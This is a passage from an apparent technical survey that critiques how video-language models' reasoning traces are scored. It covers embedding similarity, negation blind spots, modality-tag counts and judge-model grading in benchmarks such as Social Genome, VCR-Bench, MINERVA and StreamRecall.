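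Similarity-Trace rankings matched the models' accuracy more closely without examples than with one. Without examples, the six models ranked in the same order as their accuracy, except that LLaVA-Video came ahead of GPT-4o. With one example, Video-ChatGPT scored 0.448 and GPT-4o 0.433, although GPT-4o answered 63% of the questions correctly and Video-ChatGPT 26%.

The human ratings support the automatic results on accuracy and on the overall gap between the strongest and weakest models, but they contradict the Similarity-Step scores. Mathur and colleagues' claim that the ratings validate the trends in their automatic results is therefore only partly right. The fine-grained rating also depends on how densely a trace refers to low-level behaviour, so even a false detail, such as Ben's crossed arms, could raise it.

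### What unrelated text would score

Apart from the breakdowns at eight and 16 examples, every model's Similarity-Step was between 0.29 and 0.49. To interpret a score such as 0.45, a reader needs to know what an irrelevant trace would score. Video-ChatGPT and VideoChat2 scored between 0.06 and 0.11 when they broke down and produced strings such as "the the the", but a fluent explanation of some other event would probably score higher, because it would still mention people, faces and feelings.

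Tests on ordinary sentences suggest that the lowest similarity scores can be well above zero. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) compared encoder scores with human ratings of sentence pairs. For pairs that people had rated between 0 and 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, most encoders gave scores between 0.2 and 0.8, and the E5 family gave scores between 0.6 and 1. The encoders ranked the pairs reasonably well by similarity, but their raw scores did not match the human scale.

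A threshold of 0.6 can therefore be strict with one encoder and almost meaningless with another. Mathur et al. and Han et al. both use 0.6 but with different encoders, so their matches may not be equally strict. EmoCue-360's percentages also cannot be compared directly with either paper's results.

EmoCue-360's scores are also close together. On EMER, twelve of the thirteen models that Zhang and colleagues tested had average scores between 41.0% and 47.5%. Video-ChatGPT scored 44.7%, while AffectGPT, a specialised emotion model that also processes audio, scored 42.3%. These averages are not quite comparable, because those for models without audio leave out the audio cues. The thirteenth model, SECap, describes only the voice, usually in one sentence. In the two examples that Zhang and colleagues print, it describes a cheerful woman as "quite bored" and a kindly speaker as "quite worried".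 Its precision for global cues was nevertheless 43.0%, compared with 50.4% for XEmoGPT. Two examples can't show how often SECap made such mistakes, but if they were common, a gap of seven points looks small.

One remedy is to measure the score that unrelated texts receive and adjust for it. *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS* (2023), a comparison of 60 encoders, normalised each encoder's scores by its average similarity for 250,000 random sentence pairs. For Social Genome, a more demanding baseline would be the human trace for a different question about the same video, which would share the people and the setting but not the reasoning. If such traces averaged 0.40, most of the differences between models in the table would be in the small amount by which their scores exceed that baseline.

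### Negation and opposites

A trace can also be on the right topic but say the opposite of the human one, and encoders often give such pairs high scores. *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* (2021) tested this on a small hand-made set. Every model gave higher average similarity to sentences paired with their negations or with antonym versions than to pairs that experts considered highly similar, though the set was too small for a useful significance test.

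Later encoders have the same weakness. Cao used a program to negate sentences, for example turning "The horse is white" into "The horse is not white". Across the general-purpose encoders tested, the similarity between a sentence and its negation was always between 0.6 and 1. With these encoders, a threshold of 0.6 would accept almost every negated cue as a match.

A sentence that contradicts the original can even score as more similar to it than one that agrees with it. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) compared several sentences with "Global warming is real" using all-mpnet-base-v2, an encoder from the same Sentence-Transformers collection as Social Genome's. "Global warming is a hoax" scored 0.81, while "There is no doubt that global warming is real" scored 0.78. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence about grant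 funding had a similarity of 0.96 to a version with the words "very well" added, and 0.98 to its negation.

Training data may partly explain why some encoders are insensitive to negation. Many encoders learn from question-answer pairs, and "yes, he was upset" and "no, he wasn't upset" are both suitable answers to the same question. *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS* offers this explanation and finds the insensitivity in encoders trained on all the available kinds of sentence pairs. The encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2 seems to be of this type, since it was trained on a broad mixture of pairs.

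For Ben, suppose the model had written "his tone is not flat" and the similarity to h3 fell from 0.88 to 0.85. The model would have contradicted the human trace on the most informative cue, but Similarity-Step would fall by less than 0.01 and thresholded recall would still be 3 out of 4.

Encoders do detect some differences in meaning, however. *ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) gave encoders a non-English sentence, its correct English translation, and a version of that translation with one change of meaning. The encoders usually scored the correct translation as closer to the original, and negation was the easiest change to detect. They did worse when the altered sentence used an antonym, replaced a word with a more general one, or swapped who did what to whom. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

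A trace about a social interaction can easily contain these harder errors. "Ana reassures Ben" and "Ben reassures Ana" use the same words but describe different events, and a model that writes "warm" for a "cold" voice makes an antonym error. Michail and colleagues also found that accuracy on one of their datasets was about 16% lower for paragraphs than for sentences, even though only one sentence in each paragraph had changed. This drop is a particular concern for Similarity-Trace, which reduces a whole explanation to a single vector.

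Better encoders could reduce the problem. Truong and colleagues trained all-mpnet-base-v2 further on examples of negated and hedged sentences. Its similarity score for the "hoax" sentence fell from 0.81 to 0.39, and its score for the "no doubt" sentence rose from 0.78 to 0.85. On a test that requires ranking two documents correctly for two contrasting queries, its score rose from 8% to 41%, where chance is 25%. Its average over 56 general tasks fell slightly, from 58.8 to 57.1. Mathur and colleagues designed Social Genome so that researchers can replace the encoder, and Zhang and colleagues suggest an emotion-specific encoder for EmoCue-360. Either change would require rescoring every model, because scores from different encoders are not comparable.

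### Comparing the emotions named

Social Genome also includes a measure that compares the emotions named in the two traces. Mathur and colleagues use spaCy, a software library for analysing text, to extract descriptions of how a person is feeling. The score is the number of emotions that appear in both sets, where $E(R)$ is the set extracted from trace $R$:

$$\text{EmotionMetric} = |E(R_M) \cap E(R_H)|$$

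The maximum score is the number of emotions in the human trace, which is 2.23 on average. The human trace for Ben describes his gaze, words and voice but names no emotion, so the maximum is zero. The model therefore gets no credit for "disappointment", even though both traces explain the answer "disappointed".

Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4o shared an average of 0.65 emotions with the human trace and Gemini shared 0.50. Mathur and colleagues write that all models reached less than 22% of the human level, but GPT-4o's 0.65 is 29% of the human level of 2.23. The scores also varied sharply with the number of examples. GPT-4o's score fell to 0.20 with one example and rose to 0.66 with two, while Gemini's fell to 0.12 and rose to 0.42. Gemini's Similarity-Step score hardly changed across the same settings. These swings probably have more to do with how the models phrased their answers,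 or how spaCy processed them, than with how well the models understood emotions.

Counting shared emotion words misses synonyms, because "joyful" and "happy" are different strings. Han and colleagues grade final answers more leniently. They reduce each word to its base form, so that "happier" becomes "happy", then merge synonyms, and finally group specific emotions under basic ones using an emotion wheel, a diagram with basic emotions at the centre and finer distinctions towards the edge. They calculate F1 on the resulting sets and average it over five wheels.

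Applying the same procedure to traces would remove many of the false mismatches, but it would also hide some real differences. On a wheel that places both "disappointed" and "lonely" under "sad", a model would get full credit for describing Ben as lonely instead of disappointed.

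## Measuring structure: the kinds, order and number of cited cues

Similarity scores compare the content of steps. Social Genome also has measures that use only each step's modality tag. They compare which kinds of evidence two traces cite, in what order, and in how many steps. Negation doesn't distort these measures as it does an encoder's similarity scores, but they score a false cue the same as a true one with the same tag.

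### Splitting and tagging a trace

Some models did not write their traces in the format that Mathur and colleagues had asked for, so the team had to clean the output before a program could count anything. They split the text, dropped steps that repeated the question, and removed stock phrases such as "the correct answer". When the prompt included worked examples, some responses, especially from GPT-4o, copied the examples and so contained two or three traces, of which the program kept only the last. GPT-4o also sometimes gave "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that" as a reasoning step and then answered the question anyway.

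VideoChat2, Video-ChatGPT and LLaVA-Video left most of their traces untagged. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, tagged these traces, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. Tags therefore mean different things for different models. Gemini's own "vocal" tag is part of its account of where the evidence came from, while a "vocal" tag from GPT-4o-mini means only that the sentence reads like a description of a voice.

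### Counting shared kinds of evidence

Four scores count the steps of one kind that both traces contain, up to the number in the human trace. In effect, each score is the smaller of two counts. With $v_M$ and $v_H$ for the visual steps in the model and human traces:

$$\text{Visual Steps} = \min(v_M, v_H)$$

Verbal, vocal and external-knowledge steps work in the same way. A fifth score, All Modality Steps, counts the kinds of evidence that appear at least once in both traces. NumSteps is the difference in length, regardless of which trace is longer. The two traces about Ben give these results:

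| Measure | Human trace | Model trace | Score | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual steps | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Verbal steps | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Vocal steps | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| External knowledge steps | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All Modality Steps | 4 kinds | 3 kinds | 3 | 4 |
| NumSteps | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The model lost no points here for inventing the crossed arms. If the person had cited a second visual cue of any kind, the crossed arms would have earned the model a point.

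Because the human count is the maximum, these scores can't show that a model cites more evidence than people do. Mathur and colleagues nevertheless conclude from All Modality Steps that every model cited fewer pieces of evidence than the human traces contain. When Gemini was given no worked examples, its traces differed from the human ones by 5.1 steps on average, probably because they had about nine steps and the human traces had about four. Gemini therefore seems to have cited more evidence than people did, but not always the kinds in the corresponding human trace.

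Gibberish can also score well on these counts. VideoChat2 and Video-ChatGPT produced gibberish when the prompt contained eight or 16 worked examples, yet they still scored between 0.60 and 0.65 on verbal steps, about twice GPT-4o's 0.32 to 0.33. Their scores for the other kinds of evidence were close to zero, so GPT-4o-mini had probably labelled the gibberish "verbal". Because 63% of human traces contain at least one verbal step, a model that produces a single "verbal" step every time will score 0.63, regardless of the step's content.

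Other changes in the counts are harder to interpret. LLaVA-Video's score for external knowledge rose from 0.08 without examples to 1.47 with one, and the scores of Gemini and GPT-4o also rose. Mathur and colleagues take these gains as a sign that human traces can teach models to draw on external knowledge. The example may have done that, but it also showed the model when to write the words "external knowledge", and the score can't separate the two effects.

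### Comparing the order of the evidence

DifferenceSequence compares the tags as ordered lists. For Ben, the human sequence $S_H$ is visual, verbal, vocal, external knowledge, and the model's sequence $S_M$ is visual, vocal, visual, external knowledge. The score depends on the edit distance $D$, the smallest number of changes that turns one list into the other:

$$DS = 1 - \frac{D(S_M, S_H)}{|S_M| + |S_H|}$$

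Deleting "verbal" and inserting "visual" after "vocal" turns the human sequence into the model's. That is two edits on lists with a combined length of eight, so the score is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75.

Mathur and colleagues print a recursive formula for the distance. With a prime for a list without its last tag, it is:

$$D(S_M, S_H) = \min\begin{cases} D(S_M', S_H') + \delta \\ D(S_M', S_H) + 1 \\ D(S_M, S_H') + 1 \end{cases}$$

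Here $\delta$ is 0 if the two lists' last tags are the same and 1 if they differ. When one list is empty, the distance is the length of the other. In the first line, a substitution adds 1 to the distance, as in the standard Levenshtein distance. But the paper says its code treats a substitution as a deletion plus an insertion, which adds 2.

The choice makes no difference for Ben, because two substitutions counted as one edit each also give a distance of 2. It matters most when the lists have nothing in common. Suppose one trace has four visual steps and the other has four verbal steps. The printed formula gives four substitutions and a score of 1 − 4/8 = 0.5, while the code gives eight edits and a score of 0. Only the code matches the paper's statement that scores range from 0 to 1. Researchers reproducing the results could easily pick the wrong version, because RapidFuzz, the software library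 the paper used, has both. According to the documentation for its *Levenshtein module*, "distance" counts a substitution as one edit by default, while "ratio" allows only insertions and deletions and returns the normalised score directly.

With the code's costs, the formula simplifies. If $L$ is the largest number of tags that the two lists share in the same order, ignoring any gaps, then:

$$DS = \frac{2L}{|S_M| + |S_H|}$$

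For Ben, the shared tags are visual, vocal and external knowledge, which gives 6/8. This is also the F1 score for tags matched in order, so DifferenceSequence, unlike the counts, penalises both missing and extra steps.

Gemini had the highest DifferenceSequence in the study, scoring 0.46 without worked examples and 0.53 with four. Much of the gap between these scores and a perfect 1 comes from the length of Gemini's traces. If Gemini wrote about nine steps for every four by a person, even a trace containing all the human tags in the right order would score only about 0.60. With four examples, its traces were about a step shorter, which raises the maximum possible score to roughly 0.66 and could account for much of the improvement.

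The instructions may explain some of the rest, because only the annotators had to work from observations up to interpretations. If a model cited the same evidence about Ben in reverse order, with the general rule first and the lowered gaze last, its DifferenceSequence would be 0.25, even though neither order is better in this case.

The largest gap in the measure is that it never looks at the cues themselves. In the next table, a model explains why Ben is delighted, which he isn't, with evidence that isn't in the clip:

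| Tag | Human trace | Invented trace |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | Ben looks down | Ben grins |
| Verbal | he says "that's great" | he says "I got a job too" |
| Vocal | his voice is flat | he is shouting |
| External knowledge | polite congratulations often sound flat | people often shout when they are delighted |

The invented trace has a DifferenceSequence of 1, scores the maximum on every count, and shows no difference in length. Structural scores can show, for instance, that a model never cites speech or that its traces are twice as long as people's. But they measure agreement only on the kind of evidence, which is much weaker than agreement on the cue.

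### Vocal evidence from models that received no sound

The scores for vocal steps show how misleading this can be. All the models except Gemini 1.5 Flash worked without sound, and GPT-4o's prompt even said "frames" instead of "video", because the model otherwise tended to reply that it couldn't view videos. These are the scores without worked examples and with one:

| Model | Processed sound | Vocal steps, no examples | Vocal steps, one example |
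|---|---|---|---|
| LongVA | No | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Yes | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| LLaVA-Video | No | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| VideoChat2 | No | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Video-ChatGPT | No | 0.06 | 0.02 |

When models were given no examples, LongVA scored highest for citing how people sounded, although it had received no sound. Its score was nearly 80% of the maximum, which is set by the average of about 0.66 vocal steps in human traces. GPT-4o, which also received no sound, scored almost as high as Gemini.

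Mathur and colleagues report that the models inferred such evidence from the frames, as when LongVA judged a woman's tone from her dissatisfied face. The question and answer options could also have given hints, since a question about why someone is annoyed already suggests how she sounds. The same applies to verbal evidence. LongVA scored 0.81 and Gemini 0.93 on verbal steps, although LongVA could have known the words only if they appeared on screen.

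A model can do well without even a good guess. Since 47% of human traces include at least one vocal step, a model that added one sentence about someone's voice to every trace would score 0.47 and beat Gemini. The prompt listed "vocal" among the tags to use, which encouraged this. LongVA scored 0.52, more than one vocal step per trace can earn, so it must sometimes have written at least two.

Gemini had the highest vocal score whenever the prompt included worked examples, which might reflect its access to the sound. But its score fell from 0.44 to 0.30 when the first example was added, and LongVA's more than halved, though the videos were the same. The number of vocal steps evidently depends a good deal on the form of the prompt.

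The inferred tone may still be right, because a person who looks dissatisfied often sounds frustrated, and Ben's lowered gaze makes a flat voice likely. If a model that received no sound wrote "his tone is flat", the statement would pass the tests of presence, agreement and support. It would fail a test of dependence on the voice, because changing Ben's voice could not change what the model wrote. A reader who trusted the vocal tag would also count his face and voice as two independent pieces of evidence, when the model had only his face.

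Mathur and colleagues checked their automatic counts with human raters and report that 98% of modality tags were correct. The raters marked each trace 1 if all its tags were correct and 0 if any was wrong, so 98% corresponds to 47 of 48 traces. This is a stricter standard than 98% of individual tags, but it doesn't show whether the model used the cues it cites. "Vocal" is the correct tag for "Her tone suggests frustration" whether the model heard the voice, guessed from her face or made it up. The raters also accepted the tags for the garbled output of VideoChat2 and Video-ChatGPT with 16 examples, where it is hard to say what a correct tag would be.

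Newer models that accept sound can have the same problem. *When Vision Speaks for Sound* (2026) describes models that may report a heavy thud when a skateboarder hits concrete, even if the soundtrack has none. In *Exploring Audio Hallucination in Egocentric Video Understanding* (2026), the model VideoLLaMA2 described sounds almost identically with and without the audio. So Gemini's vocal steps could also have come partly from the picture.

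### Flat and layered reasoning

Two traces can have the same tags in the same order and still use the evidence differently. Ben's words, "that's great", suggest on their own that he is pleased. They support "disappointed" only when combined with his flat voice, which makes them sound merely polite. A layered trace includes the intermediate conclusion that Ben is being polite, then adds his lowered gaze. A flat trace lists the words, voice and gaze as separate signs of disappointment, even though the words alone suggest the opposite.

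Mathur and colleagues found that human traces were more layered than the models'. In their example, the person notes small cues such as a brief lip movement, combines them, and uses the result as evidence for the next inference. The models more often leave each cue on its own. They based this finding on reading representative traces from one human annotator, from Gemini and from LLaVA-Video, and Social Genome has no automatic measure of layering. Raters scored how far the steps in a trace referred to one another, and gave Gemini 4.25 out of 5 without examples and LLaVA-Video 2.5, but they saw no human traces for comparison. The models' traces may also have been less layered because the models, unlike the annotators, had to write bullet points.

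A graph could capture the difference. Each step becomes a node, and an arrow runs from a step to any later step that relies on it. *Mapping the Minds of LLMs* (2025), a study of reasoning models, defines several measures on such graphs. The most useful one here is the convergence ratio, the share of nodes that draw on more than one earlier node:

$$\gamma_C = \frac{|\{s \in V : s \text{ has more than one incoming arrow}\}|}{|V|}$$

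$V$ is the set of nodes. The companion branching ratio counts nodes with more than one outgoing arrow. Suppose both traces about Ben have the same three cues, one step of external knowledge and the answer, which makes five nodes:

| | Layered trace | Flat trace |
|---|---|---|
| Arrows | words → politeness; voice → politeness; politeness → answer; gaze → answer | each of the four steps → answer |
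| Convergence ratio | 2/5 | 1/5 |
| Longest path to the answer | 2 arrows | 1 arrow |
| DifferenceSequence between the two | 1 | 1 |

The branching ratio is zero for both, because no step leads to two others. Mathur and colleagues call the human structure "forking", but they describe several cues coming together, which convergence measures.

The arrows between steps are hard to draw because written explanations seldom state which earlier steps a conclusion relies on, so a person or another model has to decide. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) splits reasoning traces into small steps and labels the dependencies between them, including places where lines of reasoning split, merge or return to an earlier point. Like most work of this kind, it covers text benchmarks.

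Evidence from text is mixed on whether models reason in flatter structures. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) found that merging was relatively rare in its graphs of reasoning traces, and that most traces moved forward in a line with occasional branches. A line isn't flat in the sense used here, because each step builds on the one before, but it doesn't combine separate pieces of evidence either.

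Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, report a result that seems to contradict the Social Genome finding. They compared 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud with 450 model traces on the same 30 problems. GPT-4.1 rated each trace for "hierarchical organization" from 0 to 2, and the length-adjusted averages were 0.34 for people and 0.90 for models. The comparison is limited because people who think aloud leave familiar steps unsaid, and 25 of the 28 rated features were more common in the model traces. "Hierarchical" there also means nesting concepts within broader ones, which is not quite the same as combining cues. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that flat reasoning is a general property of models. A direct test would give people and models the same instructions for the same videos, turn both sets of traces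 into graphs and compare their convergence ratios.

The closest existing method for video comes from *MINERVA-Cultural* (Singh, Nagrani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 2,400 questions about videos from 18 regions. A language model turns each human trace into an "evidence graph". Each node is an observation at a particular time, an outside fact or an inference, and an arrow from one node to another means that an error in the first would prevent someone from reaching the second. The graphs for the 878 questions analysed averaged 5.0 nodes, 4.4 arrows and a depth of 2.5.

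A language model then goes through the graph from its starting points and looks for each piece of evidence in the tested model's trace. When one is missing, it labels the type of error and does not judge the nodes that depend on it. The tested model receives the missing evidence as a hint and tries again. In Ben's case, a model that missed his flat voice would not also lose credit for failing to infer that his words were merely polite. It would be told about the voice and could then try that inference again. About 22% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors were found only after the first round, including 78 reasoning errors that earlier perception errors had hidden. Gemini 2.5 Pro also did the labelling, and people agreed with 88.5% of its labels in a check of 60 questions.

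This method uses the structure of the human trace to locate errors, but it doesn't measure whether the model's own reasoning is layered. It also works better for questions with few valid routes to the answer. Singh and colleagues told annotators to include only steps that anyone would need to reach the answer, and found that models took a valid alternative route on 2% of questions. Social questions usually allow more routes. A viewer could conclude from Ben's voice and words that he is disappointed without noticing his gaze, so a missing node would not necessarily be an error.

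*R^3-VQA* (2025) uses multiple-choice questions about social videos, so it doesn't need to extract a graph from free text. The questions follow chains of cause and effect, and a model passes "Chain Consistency" only if it answers every question about a chain correctly. "Subchain Consistency" applies the same idea to parts of the chain. For Ben, three questions might cover how he sounded, whether he meant his congratulations and how he felt. A model that got only the last one right would fail. A model that got all three right can identify the links when asked about them, but it may not have used them when it explained its answer.

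## Judging each step against listed evidence

Modality tags don't record what a step claims, and an encoder can give a claim and its negation almost the same score. A judge model can detect the contradiction. Researchers give the judge a list of the evidence an answer requires, usually taken from a reference trace, and ask which items appear in the trace being scored. People can also do this, but more slowly.

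In Ben's example, the required evidence is h1 to h3 and the cited evidence is e1 to e3. The judge should find the same two matches as before, so recall and precision are again 2/3. The crossed arms (e3) no longer earn the partial credit that embeddings gave them, but the judge rejects them because they aren't on the list, without checking the video to see whether Ben's arms are crossed.

### Matching steps in VCR-Bench

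*VCR-Bench* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used this method on 1,034 questions about 859 videos. Gemini 2.0 helped draft a reference trace for each question, and people checked the drafts. The traces have 4,078 steps in total, about four per question. About 68% are perception steps, which describe something visible and when it happens. The other 32% are reasoning steps, which draw a conclusion.

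GPT-4o acts as the judge and makes two passes. To measure recall, it goes through the reference steps and marks each one as matched or unmatched. To measure precision, it splits the model's answer into steps and marks each as correct, incorrect or irrelevant. With $R$ for the reference steps and $S$ for the model's steps:

$$\text{Recall} = \frac{|R^{\text{match}}|}{|R|} \qquad \text{Precision} = \frac{|S^{\text{correct}}|}{|S^{\text{correct}}| + |S^{\text{incorrect}}|}$$

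The F1 of these two figures is the model's "CoT score" (short for "chain of thought", another name for a reasoning trace). The paper also reports all three separately for perception steps and reasoning steps.

The method catches some errors that scoring only the answer misses. Qwen2.5-VL-72B correctly answered that a cat spent most of a video on a robot's thigh, but its trace put the cat there from the start. The reference trace places the cat on a stool for the first 18 seconds, so a judge can see the contradiction.

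Ben's reference trace neither confirms nor refutes the crossed arms (e3). VCR-Bench defines such a step as irrelevant and leaves it out of the precision formula, which raises precision from 2/3 to 2/2. The prompt for GPT-4o is even more lenient. It lets a step with no counterpart in the reference count as a match if the step is logical, helpful and compatible with the correct answer. The crossed arms meet all three conditions, so precision would be 3/3. Under either rule, citing a plausible cue that isn't in the clip doesn't lower the model's precision.

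Short traces can also score very high on precision. InternVideo2.5-8B had the highest perception precision of all the models, 98.4%, but a perception recall of only 6.9%. Qi and colleagues note that the weaker models often write only one or two steps. The way the scores were averaged may also have contributed. Gemini 2.0 Flash's overall precision (62.1%) is lower than its precision for both perception (66.6%) and reasoning (64.6%), but pooling all the steps would put the overall figure between those two. Averaging by question, with full marks for a trace that has no perception steps to judge, could explain both this discrepancy and InternVideo2.5-8B's high precision.

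OpenAI's o1 had the highest CoT score, 62.8%, and the highest accuracy, 56.7%. Across models, CoT score and accuracy had a correlation of 0.89, which Qi and colleagues present as evidence that the evaluation works. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because the reference traces usually end with the answer, so a correct answer raises both scores, and because the judge has the correct answer while it grades. The CoT score also depends on how much a model writes. LLaVA-Video-7B answered slightly more questions correctly than Qwen2.5-VL-7B (32.5% compared with 30.4%), but its terse traces had a CoT score of 27.3%, well below Qwen's 38.2%.

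### Grading whole traces in MINERVA

*MINERVA* (Nagrani, Menon and colleagues, 2025), a forerunner of MINERVA-Cultural, also uses a reference trace but grades each model trace as a whole. The benchmark has 1,515 questions with five options each. People wrote all the reference traces, which average 92 words and nearly always include timestamps.

To test automatic grading, the team used two model traces for each of 200 questions. Human raters and a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, gave every trace 0, 1 or 2 points on each of four criteria. The judge graded once without the reference trace and once with it. The table shows average scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The numbers in brackets are the judge's correlation with the human raters, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none.

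| Criterion | What it asks | People | Judge without reference | Judge with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal grounding | Does the trace give times for its evidence, and are they right? | 0.44 | 0.71 (0.56) | 0.43 (0.79) |
| Perceptual correctness | Does it describe the relevant things accurately? | 0.63 | 0.68 (0.45) | 0.48 (0.59) |
| Logical reasoning | Is the logic sound, given what the trace says it perceived? | 0.77 | 0.92 (0.21) | 0.85 (0.17) |
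| Completeness | Does it include every step? | 0.73 | 0.87 (0.07) | 0.75 (0.24) |

The judge did best on temporal grounding, where it mostly had to compare timestamps in two texts. Without the reference, its scores were far too high because it could not tell wrong timestamps from correct ones.

Its grades for logic barely correlated with the human grades. The correlation was 0.17, so one set of grades accounts for about 3% of the variation in the other. The reference didn't help, and Nagrani and colleagues point out that it shouldn't be expected to, because logic depends on whether a trace is internally coherent. The judge was least reliable on logic, which is the closest of the four criteria to support, even though a text-only judge might seem best equipped to assess it.

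The correlations for perception are also less reassuring than they look, because the human raters had the reference traces too. The team explains that this saved them from having to watch the videos. Their agreement with the judge therefore shows mainly that both compared two texts in the same way, and both would probably miss a mistake that the reference and the model share.

The temporal score partly reflects how a model writes its explanation. VideoLLaMA3 and Qwen2.5-VL both answered about 35% of the questions correctly, but the judge gave them 0.10 and 0.39 for temporal grounding. Adding the four criteria to Gemini 2.0 Flash's prompt raised its overall trace score from 0.65 to 0.75, while its accuracy rose only from 51.2% to 53.5%.

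Low trace scores did expose correct answers with bad reasons. One question asked for the sum of the numbers on an electrical connector. The model had not read them, so it guessed some digits from its knowledge of the product, added them up to 8, and chose the correct option, 348.34, as the "closest", even though its stated evidence didn't support that answer. Another question asked how many cars pass while a man first speaks. The model wrote that it saw 11 and answered correctly, but it placed his first words about seven minutes too late, so its evidence came from the wrong part of the video.

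Newer models do much better on the benchmark. *VLX-VR* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an accuracy of 78.8% for its model, compared with 66.2% for the best model in the original study and 92.5% for people. When VLX-VR answered correctly, 96.2% of its traces were consistent with the reference. Training rewarded agreement with reference traces, so this figure partly shows that the model learned to write the kind of explanation that earned the reward. The paper cautions that agreement does not guarantee that a trace faithfully describes the model's internal decision process.

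### The five stages of StreamRecall

VCR-Bench's recall counts the required facts that appear in the trace. Cui, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling the Past to Answer the Present*, also examine how each fact is used there. Their benchmark, StreamRecall, has 4,983 questions about 462 videos of activities such as cooking and assembling toys. Each question is tied to a particular moment in a video and depends on earlier events. For example, when someone picks up a knife to cut vegetables, the question might be what the knife touched before.

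Models drafted the questions and evidence lists, and human annotators checked them against the videos, keeping a question only if they agreed on a single complete set of evidence. This makes recall a fairer measure than it would be for Ben, whose disappointment a viewer could infer from more than one combination of cues.

Cui and colleagues call each required piece of evidence, together with the inference that uses it, a "hop". For each of the $H$ hops in a question, the judge makes up to three yes-or-no decisions, recorded as 1 or 0. The first, $\ell_h$, is whether the trace mentions the evidence anywhere. The second, $c_h$, is whether the trace uses it to reach the answer instead of merely listing it. The third, $r_h$, is whether it plays the same logical role as in the reference. Four scores follow from these decisions:

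$$\text{Evidence recall (ER)} = \frac{\sum_h \ell_h}{H} \qquad \text{Citation recall (CR)} = \frac{\sum_h \ell_h c_h}{\sum_h \ell_h}$$

$$\text{Role accuracy (RA)} = \frac{\sum_h \ell_h c_h r_h}{\sum_h \ell_h c_h} \qquad \text{Chain completeness (CC)} = \frac{\sum_h \ell_h c_h r_h}{H}$$

The fifth score, answer faithfulness (AF), considers only the evidence that received a 1 on all three decisions. If $U$ is the set of that evidence:

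$$AF = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the model's answer follows from } U \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the terms defined earlier, this measures a form of support, not dependence.

Ben's case shows how the stages differ. The model mentions his gaze and his flat voice and uses both. But it treats the flat voice as a direct sign of disappointment, while the human trace uses it to show that his congratulations were merely polite. A strict judge would therefore mark the voice's role as wrong.

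| Stage | Score for Ben | Needed to pass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate | ER = 2/3 | 1 | Fail |
| Cite | CR = 2/2 | 1 | Pass |
| Ground | RA = 1/2 | 1 | Fail |
| Complete | CC = 1/3 | at least 0.8 | Fail |
| Derive | AF = 1 | 1 | Pass |

Whether the answer passes the last stage depends on which version of the test the judge applies. The formula counts only correctly used evidence, which here is Ben's lowered gaze, and that alone hardly establishes disappointment. The actual prompt instructs the judge to check whether the answer follows from everything the trace states. This includes the crossed arms and the general rule that such signs suggest disappointment, so the answer passes.

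Three further measures describe how errors spread. With $z_{q,k}$ equal to 1 if trace $q$ passes stage $k$, the cascade transition probability is the share of traces passing one stage that also pass the next:

$$CTP_{k \to k+1} = \frac{\sum_q z_{q,k}\, z_{q,k+1}}{\sum_q z_{q,k}}$$

First error position is the earliest stage that a trace fails, which is Locate in Ben's trace. Error propagation rate is the share of failed stages that come directly after another failed stage. Ben's trace fails three stages, and only Complete directly follows another failure, so its rate is 1/3. A trace can fail Locate and still pass Derive, as Ben's does, even though the paper describes each stage as stricter than the one before.

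### Wrong answers that follow from their reasons

Traces like this seem to be common. The table gives the results, as percentages, for the six offline models, which received up to 128 frames from the part of the video before the question.

| Model | Accuracy | ER | CR | RA | CC | AF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.6 | 62.7 | 76.4 | 62.5 | 51.4 | 94.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.2 | 67.3 | 77.2 | 64.8 | 53.4 | 95.7 |
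| Qwen3-VL-30B | 41.7 | 69.2 | 77.8 | 63.2 | 56.3 | 96.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 41.5 | 68.3 | 78.1 | 65.3 | 55.4 | 95.8 |
| GLM-4.6V | 40.9 | 69.9 | 79.0 | 69.3 | 55.8 | 95.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 52.1 | 71.0 | 80.1 | 69.8 | 59.5 | 97.2 |

The judge found that 94% to 97% of answers followed from the stated reasoning, but only 39% to 52% were correct, and the traces contained only 51% to 60% of the required chain. If the first two figures describe the same runs, at least 45% of Qwen3-VL-235B's answers were wrong but followed from its stated reasoning. The runs may differ, because accuracy appears to have been measured when the models answered without writing out their reasoning. But writing it out would have had to raise accuracy by more than 40 percentage points to close the gap.

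A wrong answer can follow from its stated reasons only if one of the reasons is false or something important is missing. Suppose a knife touched raw chicken and then bread, and the model writes that it touched only bread. The answer "bread" follows from that statement. A model can therefore almost always pass on support while often failing on presence or completeness. We can't tell from the published scores which of those two failures was more common.

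The derivability test is also easy to pass, because reasoning traces tend to state their conclusions. "I can see 11 cars" is enough to derive the answer 11. A stricter test hides the answer and asks someone to predict it from the reasoning. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) ran this test on still images. A judge given the reasoning but not the image predicted the model's answer in 94.3% of 250 cases and the correct answer in 76.4%. People doing the same task predicted the model's answer 86.2% of the time. Most of the reasoning therefore passed even the stricter test, including some that led to wrong answers.

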